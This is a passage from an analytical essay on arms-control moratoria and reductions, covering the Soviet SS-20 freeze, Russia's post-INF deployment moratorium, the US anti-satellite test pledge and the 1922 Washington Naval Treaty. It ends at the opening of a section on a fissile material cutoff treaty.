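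Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, tried several times to stop those missiles before they arrived. In October 1979 he offered to limit SS-20 deployment if NATO put off its decision. In February 1981 he proposed that both sides stop deploying new medium-range missiles in Europe. He explained in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan* that the freeze would cover quality as well as numbers. Reagan replied that November with what became known as the zero option, under which NATO would cancel its plan if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s.

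On 16 March 1982 Brezhnev told a congress of Soviet trade unions that, to set a good example, the leadership had decided on a unilateral moratorium on stationing medium-range nuclear weapons in the European part of the Soviet Union. Neuer Weg (1982), the journal of East Germany's ruling party, printed his words. The next month Lord Brockway, a British peace campaigner, told Parliament that the Soviet Union had also offered to suspend its planned replacement of older missiles and to withdraw some weapons ahead of any agreement, according to Hansard (1982), Parliament's official record.

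The Reagan administration replied the same day that the offer was "neither unilateral, nor a moratorium" (Reagan Library, 1982). It argued that the halt was not unilateral because Brezhnev had made it conditional on NATO dropping its own deployment, and not a moratorium because it covered only the European part of the Soviet Union. The build-up could continue east of the Urals, from where an SS-20 could still hit Western Europe. The administration added that the Soviet Union had already prepared new SS-20 sites on both sides of the mountains.

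A week later, in NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1982), the alliance's defence ministers objected that a freeze would preserve a Soviet monopoly, because the Soviet Union could keep all its SS-20s while NATO could deploy nothing. They counted about 300 SS-20s with some 900 warheads, roughly 200 missiles more than in December 1979.

Whether there was a monopoly depended on which weapons were counted. In the preliminary talks of 1980, Soviet negotiators wanted to include every American weapon that could strike Soviet territory from European bases or nearby aircraft carriers, including many bombers. NATO counted only longer-range land-based missiles, of which it had none. Its ministers also said they did not intend the 572 missiles to match the Soviet ones weapon for weapon. Sloan agrees, calling them a mainly symbolic, political response to the SS-20. They were supposed to tie American nuclear forces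 more closely to Europe's defence, and a freeze would have prevented that however many missiles the Soviets had.

But the timing of the freeze is hard to defend, because Brezhnev chose a baseline that suited the Soviet Union. He stopped deployment after the SS-20 force had roughly tripled and well over a year before the first American missile could arrive. The zero option's baseline favored NATO instead, since the Soviet Union would have had to destroy about 600 missiles, old and new, in return for NATO cancelling a planned deployment.

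Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the Soviet Union kept its promise. Sloan's January 1983 update puts the SS-20 force at 340, 40 more than when Brezhnev spoke. That total includes any missiles added east of the Urals, which the promise allowed, so the increase doesn't prove a breach. British ministers reported in Hansard (1983) that the number of SS-4s and SS-5s had fallen from 300 to about 250. The Soviet Union may have been carrying out the promised withdrawal or just retiring old missiles.

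When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet Union left the Geneva talks and announced that it was rescinding the moratorium. The following March, a British MP asked whether a new SS-20 base was a breach. A defence minister answered by pointing to the Soviet announcement, which meant there was no longer a moratorium to breach (Hansard, 1984).

Gorbachev tried again in April 1985 with a seven-month halt to deployments aimed at Western Europe, which he would extend only if the United States stopped deploying too. The Los Angeles Times (1985) compared the move to Brezhnev's failed moratorium. In July the British government complained that the SS-20 total had risen from 414 to 423 (Hansard, 1985). As in 1983, the total covered the whole country, so it could not show whether the Soviet Union had broken a promise that applied to only one region.

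In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It covered conventional as well as nuclear missiles and applied worldwide, so it no longer mattered which side of the Urals a missile was on. The result was much closer to Reagan's zero option than to Brezhnev's freeze, although NATO had to deploy its missiles first and the Soviet Union needed a new leader who would accept very unequal reductions.

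### What Russia gave up in 2019

On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it was leaving the INF Treaty because it believed Russia had fielded a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. The next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits*, Vladimir Putin promised at a meeting with his foreign and defence ministers that if Russia developed intermediate-range or shorter-range weapons, it would not deploy them in Europe or anywhere else until American ones were in the corresponding regions.

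News reports and specialists have since described this promise in three ways. Cleobury calls it a moratorium on development, as does Reuters' *Putin says Russia to resume production of nuclear-capable intermediate range missiles* (2024). AFP (2024) calls it a moratorium on production. Liang (2025) and most others call it a moratorium on deployment. The official statements can settle most of this disagreement.

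The promise never covered development. Putin's condition assumed that Russia might develop the missiles. The American Society of International Law (ASIL 2019) reported him saying that the Americans were doing research, development and design work and "we will do the same". Three days later, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2019), his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that by 2020 Russia would develop a new missile based on the Kalibr, a naval cruise missile.

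The text that comes closest to a wider promise is Putin (2019), *Statement by the President of the Russian Federation Vladimir Putin*, issued on 5 August, just after the treaty ended. Putin declared that Russia would develop, produce and deploy land-based missiles only when it had to respond. If the United States finished developing such missiles and started to produce them, Russia would begin a full-scale effort to develop its own. He then repeated the rule on deployment, region by region. Russia therefore promised to match American development and production, and to refrain from deployment. The first promise is very weak, since Russia itself would judge how far the Americans had got, and Shoigu had already set a deadline for one new missile.

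In October 2020 Putin reaffirmed the moratorium and described it as one on deployment. He gave a broader account on 28 June 2024, telling his security council that in 2019 Russia had announced it would neither produce the missiles nor deploy them until the United States did. According to a report carried by PBS, he added that Russia had produced none since. Accounts of a production moratorium presumably come from these remarks. However, he had opened the same meeting by calling it a moratorium on deployment, and the Foreign Ministry also used the word "deployment" when it ended the restriction in 2025.

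Russia therefore plainly gave up only deployment. It may also have held back on production, but if it had gone ahead, no other government could have cited a clear text that ruled production out.

### The missile that was already in the field

NATO rejected the offer almost at once. Liang (2025) writes in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that the allies refused on the grounds that Russia had already deployed missiles of the banned kind and was therefore breaking its own moratorium. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the United States had told its allies that Russia had four battalions equipped with the 9M729. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear forces, thinks Russia may have formed a fifth since then.

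If the American account is right, the moratorium would have frozen deployments with one side already ahead, as in 1982. Russia would have kept several battalions, while the United States would have agreed not to deploy in Europe a class of missile it did not yet have. The text contained no grandfathering clause for the 9M729 because Russia denied that the missile needed one, putting its range at 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's lower limit. American officials said they had watched it fly further in tests.

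Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian missile specialist who contributed a case study to Bidgood and Revill, points out that Russia displayed the missile to foreign officials in January 2019 and that the United States and most NATO countries ignored the event. They probably should have gone, if only to ask questions. But observers can't determine a cruise missile's range by looking at its casing, so the display could not have resolved the dispute.

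Putin (2020) later made a better offer in *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation*. He still maintained that the 9M729 had complied with the treaty, but he said that Russia would "continue not to deploy" it in the European part of the country if NATO took matching steps. He also proposed that NATO could inspect Russian bases in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, for 9M729s. In return, Russia could inspect the American Aegis Ashore missile defence sites in Romania and Poland, because it suspected that their Mk-41 launchers could also fire cruise missiles.

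Naming the missile type avoided the argument over range, because inspectors would have looked for that type whatever its range. Russia's worry about the Mk-41 launchers was also reasonable, since navies fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from them and the US Army later built a land-based system, Typhon, around a variant. But finding no 9M729s in Kaliningrad would have proved little about bases elsewhere in European Russia, and crews can drive the 9M729's launchers away. Agreeing to the phrase "continue not to deploy" would also have meant accepting that there were no 9M729s in European Russia to begin with.

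The United States showed interest only in the winter of 2021 to 2022, when Russia was massing troops around Ukraine. The draft that Russia proposed in December 2021 would instead have barred each country from deploying the missiles outside its own territory, or anywhere inside it from which they could hit the other. That would have kept American missiles out of Germany while letting Russia aim any number of missiles at Germany from its western regions, because they cannot reach the United States from there. American officials said in January that they were willing to discuss limits on such missiles and transparency measures, but they broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

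### The end of the moratorium, and whether it slowed anything

Putin's 2019 promise depended on two words he had not defined, "deploy" and "region". In September 2023 the US Navy took a containerised launcher to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise. The Army took Typhon to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. Russia treated these visits as evidence of deployment. The United States had also agreed with Germany in 2024 to station such missiles in the country, though by summer 2025 it was reviewing the plan.

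Russia also raised the question of what counts as deployment when it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024. Stefanovich argues that this was a test launch in battle conditions and not a deployment. That reading is strained, because a missile fired in an attack must already have been in a place where it could be used. The most he can claim is that one launch is not the same as putting a regular unit into service.

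On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the ministry said events were moving towards the "de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. The Associated Press' *Russia will no longer abide by self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles* (2025) said the decision could start a new arms race. Under the original terms, American missiles in the Philippines would have released Russia from its promise in Asia. Release in Europe depended on counting as a deployment either a short exercise on Bornholm or a plan for Germany that had not yet been carried out. A lawyer applying the International Law Commission's test would find it equally difficult to call the withdrawal entirely arbitrary and to say that the condition had been met.

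Three days before the announcement, Putin had said that serial production of the Oreshnik was under way. According to Stefanovich, the missile was on duty in Belarus by the end of December. Russia could break out in less than five months because the moratorium had not required it to stop development, and Putin had publicly dropped any restraint on production a year earlier.

Stefanovich still thinks the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. His main evidence is that Russia deployed no missiles of these ranges on a meaningful scale between 2019 and the middle of 2025. This is true only if one excludes the 9M729 battalions, which were the original subject of the dispute. He also acknowledges that Russia may instead have lacked the technology and factories to build more. The record fits both explanations. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials reported that Russia was now firing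 the 9M729 at their country, which is consistent either with restraint that had just ended or with Russia using a stock it already had.

Russia also gave up little because the moratorium, like the INF Treaty, covered only ground-launched missiles. In his August 2019 statement, Putin listed the weapons Russia would rely on in the meantime, including air-launched missiles and the ship-launched Kalibr, which can hit many of the same targets. Meanwhile the United States, which had promised nothing, developed Typhon and a long-range hypersonic weapon, and in October 2021 it tested a new short-range missile beyond its original limit of 499 kilometres. If the moratorium slowed anything, it was on the Russian side, and even that may have justified a more serious reply than NATO gave in 2019.

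### What each word of the anti-satellite pledge leaves free

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. Five months earlier, Russia had fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites about 480 kilometres up. The collision produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules. Objects in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres a second, so a bolt-sized fragment can wreck a spacecraft.

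The pledge is short, and each of its qualifying words removes something from its scope.

| Word | What it means here | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive | The missile breaks up an object in orbit | Near misses, flights aimed at an empty point in space, tests of components |
| Direct-ascent | The missile climbs straight to its target from the ground, a ship or an aircraft, without entering orbit | Co-orbital weapons, which are satellites that manoeuvre close to another satellite and then damage it |
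| Missile | A physical interceptor | Lasers, jamming and cyberattacks |
| Test | A trial | Research, production, possession, deployment and use in war |

A state can do much to develop an anti-satellite weapon without destroying anything. It can launch an interceptor, track a satellite and deliberately steer past it. Russia launched its missile several times before it hit a satellite in 2021. Missile defence tests also help, because hitting a warhead above the atmosphere requires most of the same capabilities as hitting a satellite. In 2008 the United States used a naval missile defence interceptor to destroy one of its own failing satellites, and it still tests that family of interceptors against ballistic targets, whose debris soon falls back to Earth. China described a launch in July 2014 as a missile defence test, while the United States called it a non-destructive anti-satellite test.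 Looking for debris could not have shown which description was correct.

The 2008 case also raises the question of what counts as a "test". American officials said at the time that they were protecting people on the ground from the satellite's toxic fuel. That may well have been true, but the shot also proved that the interceptor worked against satellites. Under the 2022 wording, a government could do the same thing and say it was a safety measure, not a test. Los Alamos relied on a similar distinction when it conducted safety experiments during the nuclear moratorium.

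The United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests at any height, which is stricter than it had to be, because how long debris lasts depends mostly on altitude. China destroyed a weather satellite about 860 kilometres up in 2007, and much of the debris will stay in orbit for decades. The American intercept of 2008 and an Indian test in 2019 both took place below 300 kilometres, and most of the fragments fell back within months. The United States could have pledged only to keep its tests low, but it would then have had to defend a specific limit on altitude or fragments, much as the nuclear powers had to defend their different yield limits.

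### The vote, and the states that had already tested

In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, which calls on all states to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a direct-ascent missile, the United States voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge themselves, though most of them have no such weapon to test. They include every member of the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

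Sarah Erickson, in another contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, is more hopeful. She thinks the debate in New York gave other states a share in writing the measure, and she notes that 54 space companies from 17 countries have endorsed it. But she adds that the General Assembly has endorsed the pledge only once. Russia's own initiative is a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space. Russia has brought it back to the Assembly every year since 2014, and two more states joined it in 2025.

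Cleobury says no country opposes the American pledge in principle, but some do not want to support an American initiative. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy who also wrote for Bidgood and Revill, thinks Russia and China resist a proposal from the United States more than they would the same proposal from a third party. He suggests letting countries in the Global South take the lead.

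Rivalry explains part of the vote, but Russia and China also had a substantive objection. The United States had destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008 and had a working interceptor in service, so it was giving up a test it no longer needed, and the pledge did not require it to dismantle anything. Pakistan makes a similar complaint about the proposed halt to producing fissile material. But the objection is weaker coming from Russia and China, because they have also tested successfully and would keep what they learned. Their own draft treaty on weapons in space is also selective. It would ban placing weapons in orbit, where they fear American plans, but would still let states develop and test ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which both of them have.

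The objection is stronger coming from a country that has never tested. It would have to give up the only demonstration that everyone finds convincing, which four other countries have already made. But it would lose less than a latecomer does under a nuclear test ban, because it could learn most of what it needed from missile defence tests and near misses. India's 2019 weapon grew out of its missile defence programme. This helps answer the complaint that the pledge is unfair, but it also means that the pledge does little to stop anti-satellite weapons from spreading.

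Supporters can reply that the main target was always debris, not the spread of the weapons. Debris threatens all satellites in nearby orbits, whoever owns them. A state that stops creating it therefore does some good even if it keeps its missiles, just as France's 1974 promise ended fallout in the Pacific even though France kept its nuclear weapons. The pledge is also very hard to break in secret, because radars and telescopes in several countries, some of them commercial, would detect the fragments within hours or days.

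The debris argument is convincing, but it does not justify limiting the moratorium to "direct-ascent" tests, which reduces its coverage and adds very little clarity. Soviet tests of a co-orbital weapon between 1968 and 1982 left hundreds of fragments in orbit. A destructive co-orbital test would do the same harm as a missile strike and would be about as visible. Co-orbital weapons are difficult to define, since a satellite that can approach another to repair it can also ram it, but a ban on deliberately breaking up satellites does not require that definition.

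### Checking an event and checking a location

An anti-satellite test is a single event that leaves evidence in orbit. Missile deployment is ongoing, so monitors must check for it repeatedly over a large area, and the army they are monitoring has good military reasons to hide its launchers. In 2019 the United States and Russia disagreed about both whether the 9M729 belonged to the banned class and where it was. Brezhnev's and Putin's regional limits made verification harder, because even an accurate national missile count could not show whether either leader had kept his word.

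On the other hand, deployment matters more to the people within range. If NATO and Russia had both kept such missiles out of Europe, and both had been able to check, European governments would have had more warning before an attack. The anti-satellite pledge gives satellite operators no comparable protection in a war, because the United States could fire its interceptors at satellites on the first day without breaking its pledge. Those strikes would create a great deal of debris.

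A halt limited to testing can sometimes help end a whole weapons programme. In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov declared a moratorium on launching anti-satellite weapons into space for as long as other states refrained. Two years later, after the first successful American test, Congress barred the Air Force from firing its new air-launched missile at objects in orbit unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. The Air Force could not finish proving the weapon, costs rose, and the programme ended in 1988. The restriction worked because the missile still needed tests, whereas the American interceptor of 2022 no longer did.

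Italy proposed in 2025 that states consider making the commitment legally binding. A treaty would make sudden withdrawal harder, but its drafters would have to decide whether a government may shoot down a falling satellite for safety reasons, and who else has to agree that the danger is real.

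## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: scrapping ships and pausing construction

The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 is the clearest precedent for combining a pause with a reversal. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to suspend most building of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for about ten years. The three largest navies also had to get rid of dozens of ships that were in service or under construction. These terms were much more demanding than the later pledges on missiles and anti-satellite tests, which left every existing weapon in place.

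### Sharing out the cuts

In 1921 the United States was building 15 capital ships. Japan wanted a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, all less than eight years old, and Britain had ordered four very large ships to keep up. On 12 November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing the ships he wanted each navy to scrap. His plan, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), covered nearly 1.9 million tons, more than half of it in unfinished ships. Hughes also proposed a "naval holiday" of at least ten years, during which no navy would build new capital ships.

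Hughes chose to divide the cuts according to each navy's existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships. He argued that every nation was equally free to compete and could find grounds for building more. A debate about what each navy needed would probably have gone on for years. Under his rule, all of them could cut without changing their relative rank. The rule also suited the United States, which had more than twice as many new ships under construction as Japan.

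The ratio was 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, while France and Italy each got a third of the American figure. The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American total and got 60. In advice to their delegation, quoted in Matthew Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022), naval officials in Tokyo called 70 per cent "absolutely mandatory", but they expected a much fiercer building race if the conference failed and knew Japan would lose it. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought the ratio would at least constrain two far stronger rivals. Another senior officer, Katō Kanji, reportedly shouted in tears that war with America had started that day.

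The table uses figures from the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as the British Foreign Office published it in 1924.

| Power | Ceiling for the replacement fleet (tons) | Ships kept at first | Completed ships given up at once | Unfinished or planned ships given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 18 | 15 | 13 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 22 | 20 | 4 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 | 10 | 6, plus 8 not yet begun |
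| France | 175,000 | 10 | None | None |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10 | None | None |

The ceilings applied to the replacements for the retained ships, so the navies would have reached the exact ratio only in 1942. Until then, Britain had somewhat more tonnage than the United States because many of its ships were older, and Japan had about 57 per cent of the American total. France and Italy scrapped nothing at first. New Zealand's delegate, Sir John Salmond (1922), explained in his report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, that their fleets were already small enough in proportion to the others.

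### What the definitions left out

For ships built from then on, the treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons "or which carries a gun with a calibre exceeding 8 inches". This definition had the advantage that nobody had to argue about what a ship was for, but it let a navy build as many ships as it liked just below both limits. The definition of an aircraft carrier also covered only ships above 10,000 tons. Japan designed the smaller Ryūjō to stay outside it, and the parties did not close that gap until 1930.

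The drafters also had to decide how to measure a ship's tonnage. An official statement of December 1921 equated 35,000 tons by British measurement with 37,000 by American (*Smaller Navies*, in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive). The treaty introduced a common measure, standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans, because a ship could carry more fuel without using up tonnage allowance. Completed ships kept their old national ratings.

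The treaty provided for no inspectors, and the parties only had to tell each other the dates, dimensions and displacement of new ships. Although rivals could count a ship's guns, they could not check its weight. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers of the following years were well over the 10,000-ton limit.

New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Navies had been planning much larger ships, including four Japanese ships of about 47,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Britain's HMS Hood already exceeded the limit at 41,200 tons, but a grandfathering rule let Britain keep her. Drafters of AI treaties now cite the case as a precedent for setting thresholds below current practice.

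### How the scrapping and the holiday worked

Each navy had six months from the treaty's entry into force in August 1923 to make its surplus ships useless for war. It had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio, and either the side armour or the engines. Within 18 months it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target, and it could keep only one target ship at a time. A party could suspend most of the treaty if it went to war, but it still could not turn a scrapped ship back into a warship. This made breakout slow, because a navy could replace its scrapped battleships only by building new ones. A halt to producing fissile material would not slow breakout in this way unless it also covered existing stocks.

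The holiday barred the three largest navies from laying the keel of a new capital ship until 12 November 1931, ten years after Hughes's speech. Two British ships, discussed below, were exempt. France and Italy could start in 1927, since the war had badly disrupted their fleets. After the holiday, a navy could replace a ship when it reached 20 years of age and begin work on the replacement when the old ship was 17. A navy could immediately replace a ship that sank by accident. Naval architects could keep designing ships throughout the holiday.

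Salmond wrote that the conference had replaced the holiday with a timetable. The treaty lists, for each year up to 1942, how many ships the United States, Britain and Japan could each begin and which old ones they would scrap in return. Governments therefore knew what would happen when the pause ended, although the treaty could lapse after 1936 if any party gave two years' notice.

### The Mutsu and four other battleships

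Hughes's plan treated the Japanese battleship Mutsu as unfinished and therefore due for scrapping. Japan regarded the ship as complete, and the public had helped to pay for it. A press report of 14 December in Papers Past describes Katō Tomosaburō pleading to keep it because feeling in Japan was intense. Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, agreed on condition that the ratio stayed the same.

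Keeping the Mutsu would give Japan two battleships that reflected the lessons of Jutland, the great British–German naval battle of 1916. The Americans therefore completed the Colorado and the West Virginia, which were over 90 per cent finished according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018), and gave up two older ships. Britain had only the Hood, which was partly a post-Jutland design, so it got permission to build two new battleships and agreed to scrap four old ones when the new ones were ready. Japan gave up the older Settsu, which Hughes would have let it keep. Navy General Board, another naval history site, traces all five additional battleships to the dispute over the Mutsu.

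Total tonnage rose only slightly, but the fleets became considerably more powerful. Britain arguably did best, because it had entered the conference with no capital ships under construction. Salmond called the result an improvement on the original plan and noted that it would reduce unemployment in the shipyards. The negotiators could at least use the ratio to work out what each side should receive in return for the Mutsu. Without it, a concession to Japan could have reopened the entire bargain.

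### Aircraft carriers and improvements to old ships

The treaty limited most aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons, but each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons, and "in order to effect economy" it could use hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on its 15 unfinished ships and wanted to recover some of the money. It turned two battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga. Japan chose the Akagi and the Amagi, but an earthquake wrecked the Amagi's hull in 1923, so the navy converted the battleship Kaga instead.

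Hughes had proposed a total of 80,000 tons of carriers each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. The treaty raised these limits to 135,000 and 81,000, which left plenty of room for large conversions. Drafters also classed all existing carriers as experimental, so their owners could replace them at any age. In 1922 few admirals thought carriers would decide a naval war, and the exception for conversions seemed a way to avoid waste. It gave the American and Japanese navies large carriers, probably much earlier than they would otherwise have had them. Two of the converted ships, the Akagi and the Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

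The drafters also had to stop navies from evading the construction holiday by rebuilding their old ships. They allowed up to 3,000 extra tons per ship for new protection against aircraft and submarines, such as thicker decks and underwater bulges. Otherwise, the three largest navies could not change the side armour or the size and number of the main guns, although Britain could finish work already under way on the Renown. France and Italy could fit heavier guns and armour because they had fewer modern ships.

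The rule did not mention engines, which several navies later replaced, or gun elevation, which affects range. Britain and the United States argued about elevation for years. The US Navy also combined two exceptions when it built the Lexington and the Saratoga to about 36,000 tons and attributed the extra 3,000 tons to the allowance for defensive improvements.

### The freeze on Pacific bases

A separate clause froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines, on Guam or in the Aleutians. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island groups, including the Kuriles and the Bonins. None of the three could add coastal defences or improve repair facilities there, but they could replace worn-out equipment. The clause exempted Hawaii, Australia and New Zealand, and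 it did not extend as far west as Singapore, where Britain later built a major base.

Japan needed this clause to accept the ratio. A fleet that has crossed thousands of kilometres of ocean needs somewhere to refuel and make repairs. Without strong bases in the western Pacific, the American fleet would have found it very hard to attack Japan, even with five ships for every three of Japan's. Costlow quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who judged that the treaty left neither navy able to conduct offensive operations against the other. The United States may have given up little, since Congress was unlikely to pay for large new bases there anyway.

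### Tonnage saved, and the turn to cruisers

Hughes's figures, minus the ships that the Mutsu settlement spared, show that the three largest navies gave up roughly 980,000 tons of new capital ships. That includes the hulls they converted into carriers but not the eight ships that Japan had only planned. The financial effect is harder to calculate. The United States lost the $330 million it had already spent, but governments saved the money they would have needed to finish, crew and maintain the ships. Britain's two new battleships cost about £7.5 million each, so its four cancelled ships, which were larger, would probably have cost at least £30 million.

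Navies spent some of the savings on cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Britain's newest large cruisers were already close to 10,000 tons, with slightly smaller guns, but most other cruisers were much smaller. Designers everywhere treated the maximum as a target. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) calls the result a type that no navy could do without, although European navies' war experience gave no reason to build it. Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, said the limit had made nearly every British cruiser obsolete at once, according to the 1927 article *New Cruisers* in Papers Past. By September 1925 Britain was building five ships of the new type at about £3 million each, and a newspaper report in Papers Past predicted a new arms race in cruisers instead of battleships.

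Hughes had tried to prevent this. His plan would have limited the United States and Britain to 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan to 270,000, with separate limits for submarines. At the conference, Britain proposed abolishing submarines altogether. When that failed, it refused to limit the ships it needed to fight them. Salmond reports Britain's argument that it had needed at least 3,000 vessels against German submarines during the war, even though usually only nine or ten of them had operated near its coasts at any one time. France formally stated that the ratios could not extend to other types of ship. Hughes left out aircraft because navies could easily adapt commercial ones.

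### The 1930 extension and Japan's departure

The parties met again in London in 1930. The treaty they signed there, which NavWeaps reproduces as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the halt on laying down replacement capital ships through 1936, with some exceptions for France and Italy. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to remove nine more old capital ships from their battle fleets, and they finally limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

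The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that, under the agreement, Britain would cancel three cruisers with 8-inch guns and stop at 15 (Hansard, 1930). *First Lord Explains*, in Papers Past, adds that the United States had planned 23 but would complete no more than 15 before 1936, with three more to follow, and that Japan would stay at 12. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so the other three countries added an escape clause. According to a press report in Papers Past that quotes the clause, a party could announce an increase and give its reasons, and the others could then make a proportionate increase.

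On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. Its ambassador, Hirosi Saito, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted the "discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. At the next London conference, Japan proposed that every navy be allowed to build up to the same limit.

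The chief American delegate, Norman Davis, rejected this in January 1936. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, he argued that equal fleets would not provide equal security, because security also depends on distance, bases, coastlines and armies. A country that geography already protects would gain a large advantage from an equal fleet. This was a reasonable defence of unequal numbers, but the stronger power could use it forever, and Japanese officers had resented the ratio since 1922. A ratio based on current strength is easiest to agree at the start, but a rising state will probably want to change it.

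The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in March 1936, but it did not reduce total tonnage, and Japan and Italy did not sign it, as Davis (1936) told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*. The old limits expired on 31 December, and Britain laid the keels of two battleships the next day. In November 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. Its designers had started work in 1934, when the Washington Treaty was still in force but did not prohibit design work.

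### Whether the treaty stopped a race or redirected one

Goldstein and Maurer (1994), in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, write that the conference averted a looming race in "monster capital ships", though the race resumed in the mid-1930s. The political scientist Hedley Bull, cited in the book's foreword, warned that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. Costlow emphasises that shift and quotes the historian Stephen Roskill, who thought the conference had ensured that one important class of ship would grow substantially in size and armament.

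Judging by tonnage, the treaty seems to have stopped more construction than it redirected. By early 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan together had built or planned about 53 cruisers with 8-inch guns. At 10,000 tons each, these would total at most 530,000 tons, compared with some 980,000 tons of cancelled capital ships. Navies would also have built many cruisers without a treaty, though probably smaller ones. The case for redirection is stronger for carriers, because the conversion clause let navies build them directly from capital ship hulls.

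Costlow also objects that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts that governments had already decided to make. Since 1919, Britain had planned on the assumption that it would fight no major war for ten years, and Congress wanted to balance the budget. Katō Tomosaburō admitted that Japan had no chance of completing its planned fleet. Some of the 980,000 tons would certainly never have gone to sea. But Japan's naval officials still expected a harder race if the talks failed, and Hughes said no power could be expected to make these sacrifices alone. A government that cannot afford a race may still keep building while its rivals do. The treaty probably ended the battleship race several years earlier than a lack of money would have.

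Goldstein and Maurer also blame the arms control system for slowing British and American rearmament in the 1930s. Costlow agrees but points out that the United States often failed to build even what the treaties allowed. The tonnage limits left room for those ships, and the direct reasons they weren't built were Congress and the hope of further agreements.

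## The proposed fissile material treaty: stop production or also reduce stocks

The Washington powers paused construction and scrapped existing ships in one treaty. Governments have argued for more than thirty years about whether a treaty on nuclear explosive material should only stop production or also reduce existing stocks, and they have yet to negotiate a text.

### What a production halt would limit

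Nuclear weapons use two fissile materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for weapons, and enrichment plants raise that share, usually with gas centrifuges. Most regulations treat uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as directly usable in weapons, and weapon-grade uranium is usually enriched to above 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and reprocessing plants separate it chemically from spent fuel. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, points out that even plutonium from ordinary power reactors would work in a simple bomb, although weapon designers prefer a purer mixture.

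In *Policy and Technical Issues Facing a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, Mian and von Hippel call producing fissile material the largest obstacle to building nuclear weapons. Based on past American and Soviet production, they assume that an average warhead requires 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Once production stops, a state can add only as many warheads as its reserve allows. But it keeps its existing warheads and can reuse the material from old ones, because weapon plutonium lasts for thousands of years. A state with a large reserve could keep expanding its arsenal for decades under a complete production ban.

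Each superpower proposed a halt to production during the Cold War, and each time the other refused. In 1957 the UN General Assembly called for an end to production and for the transfer of existing stocks to peaceful uses. Mian and von Hippel think the United States supported this partly to preserve its lead over the Soviet Union in fissile material. The Soviet Union suggested a halt in 1982. Both countries accepted the idea after the Cold War, when they were dismantling thousands of warheads and mainly wanted to restrain other countries.

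### The Shannon mandate and the two names

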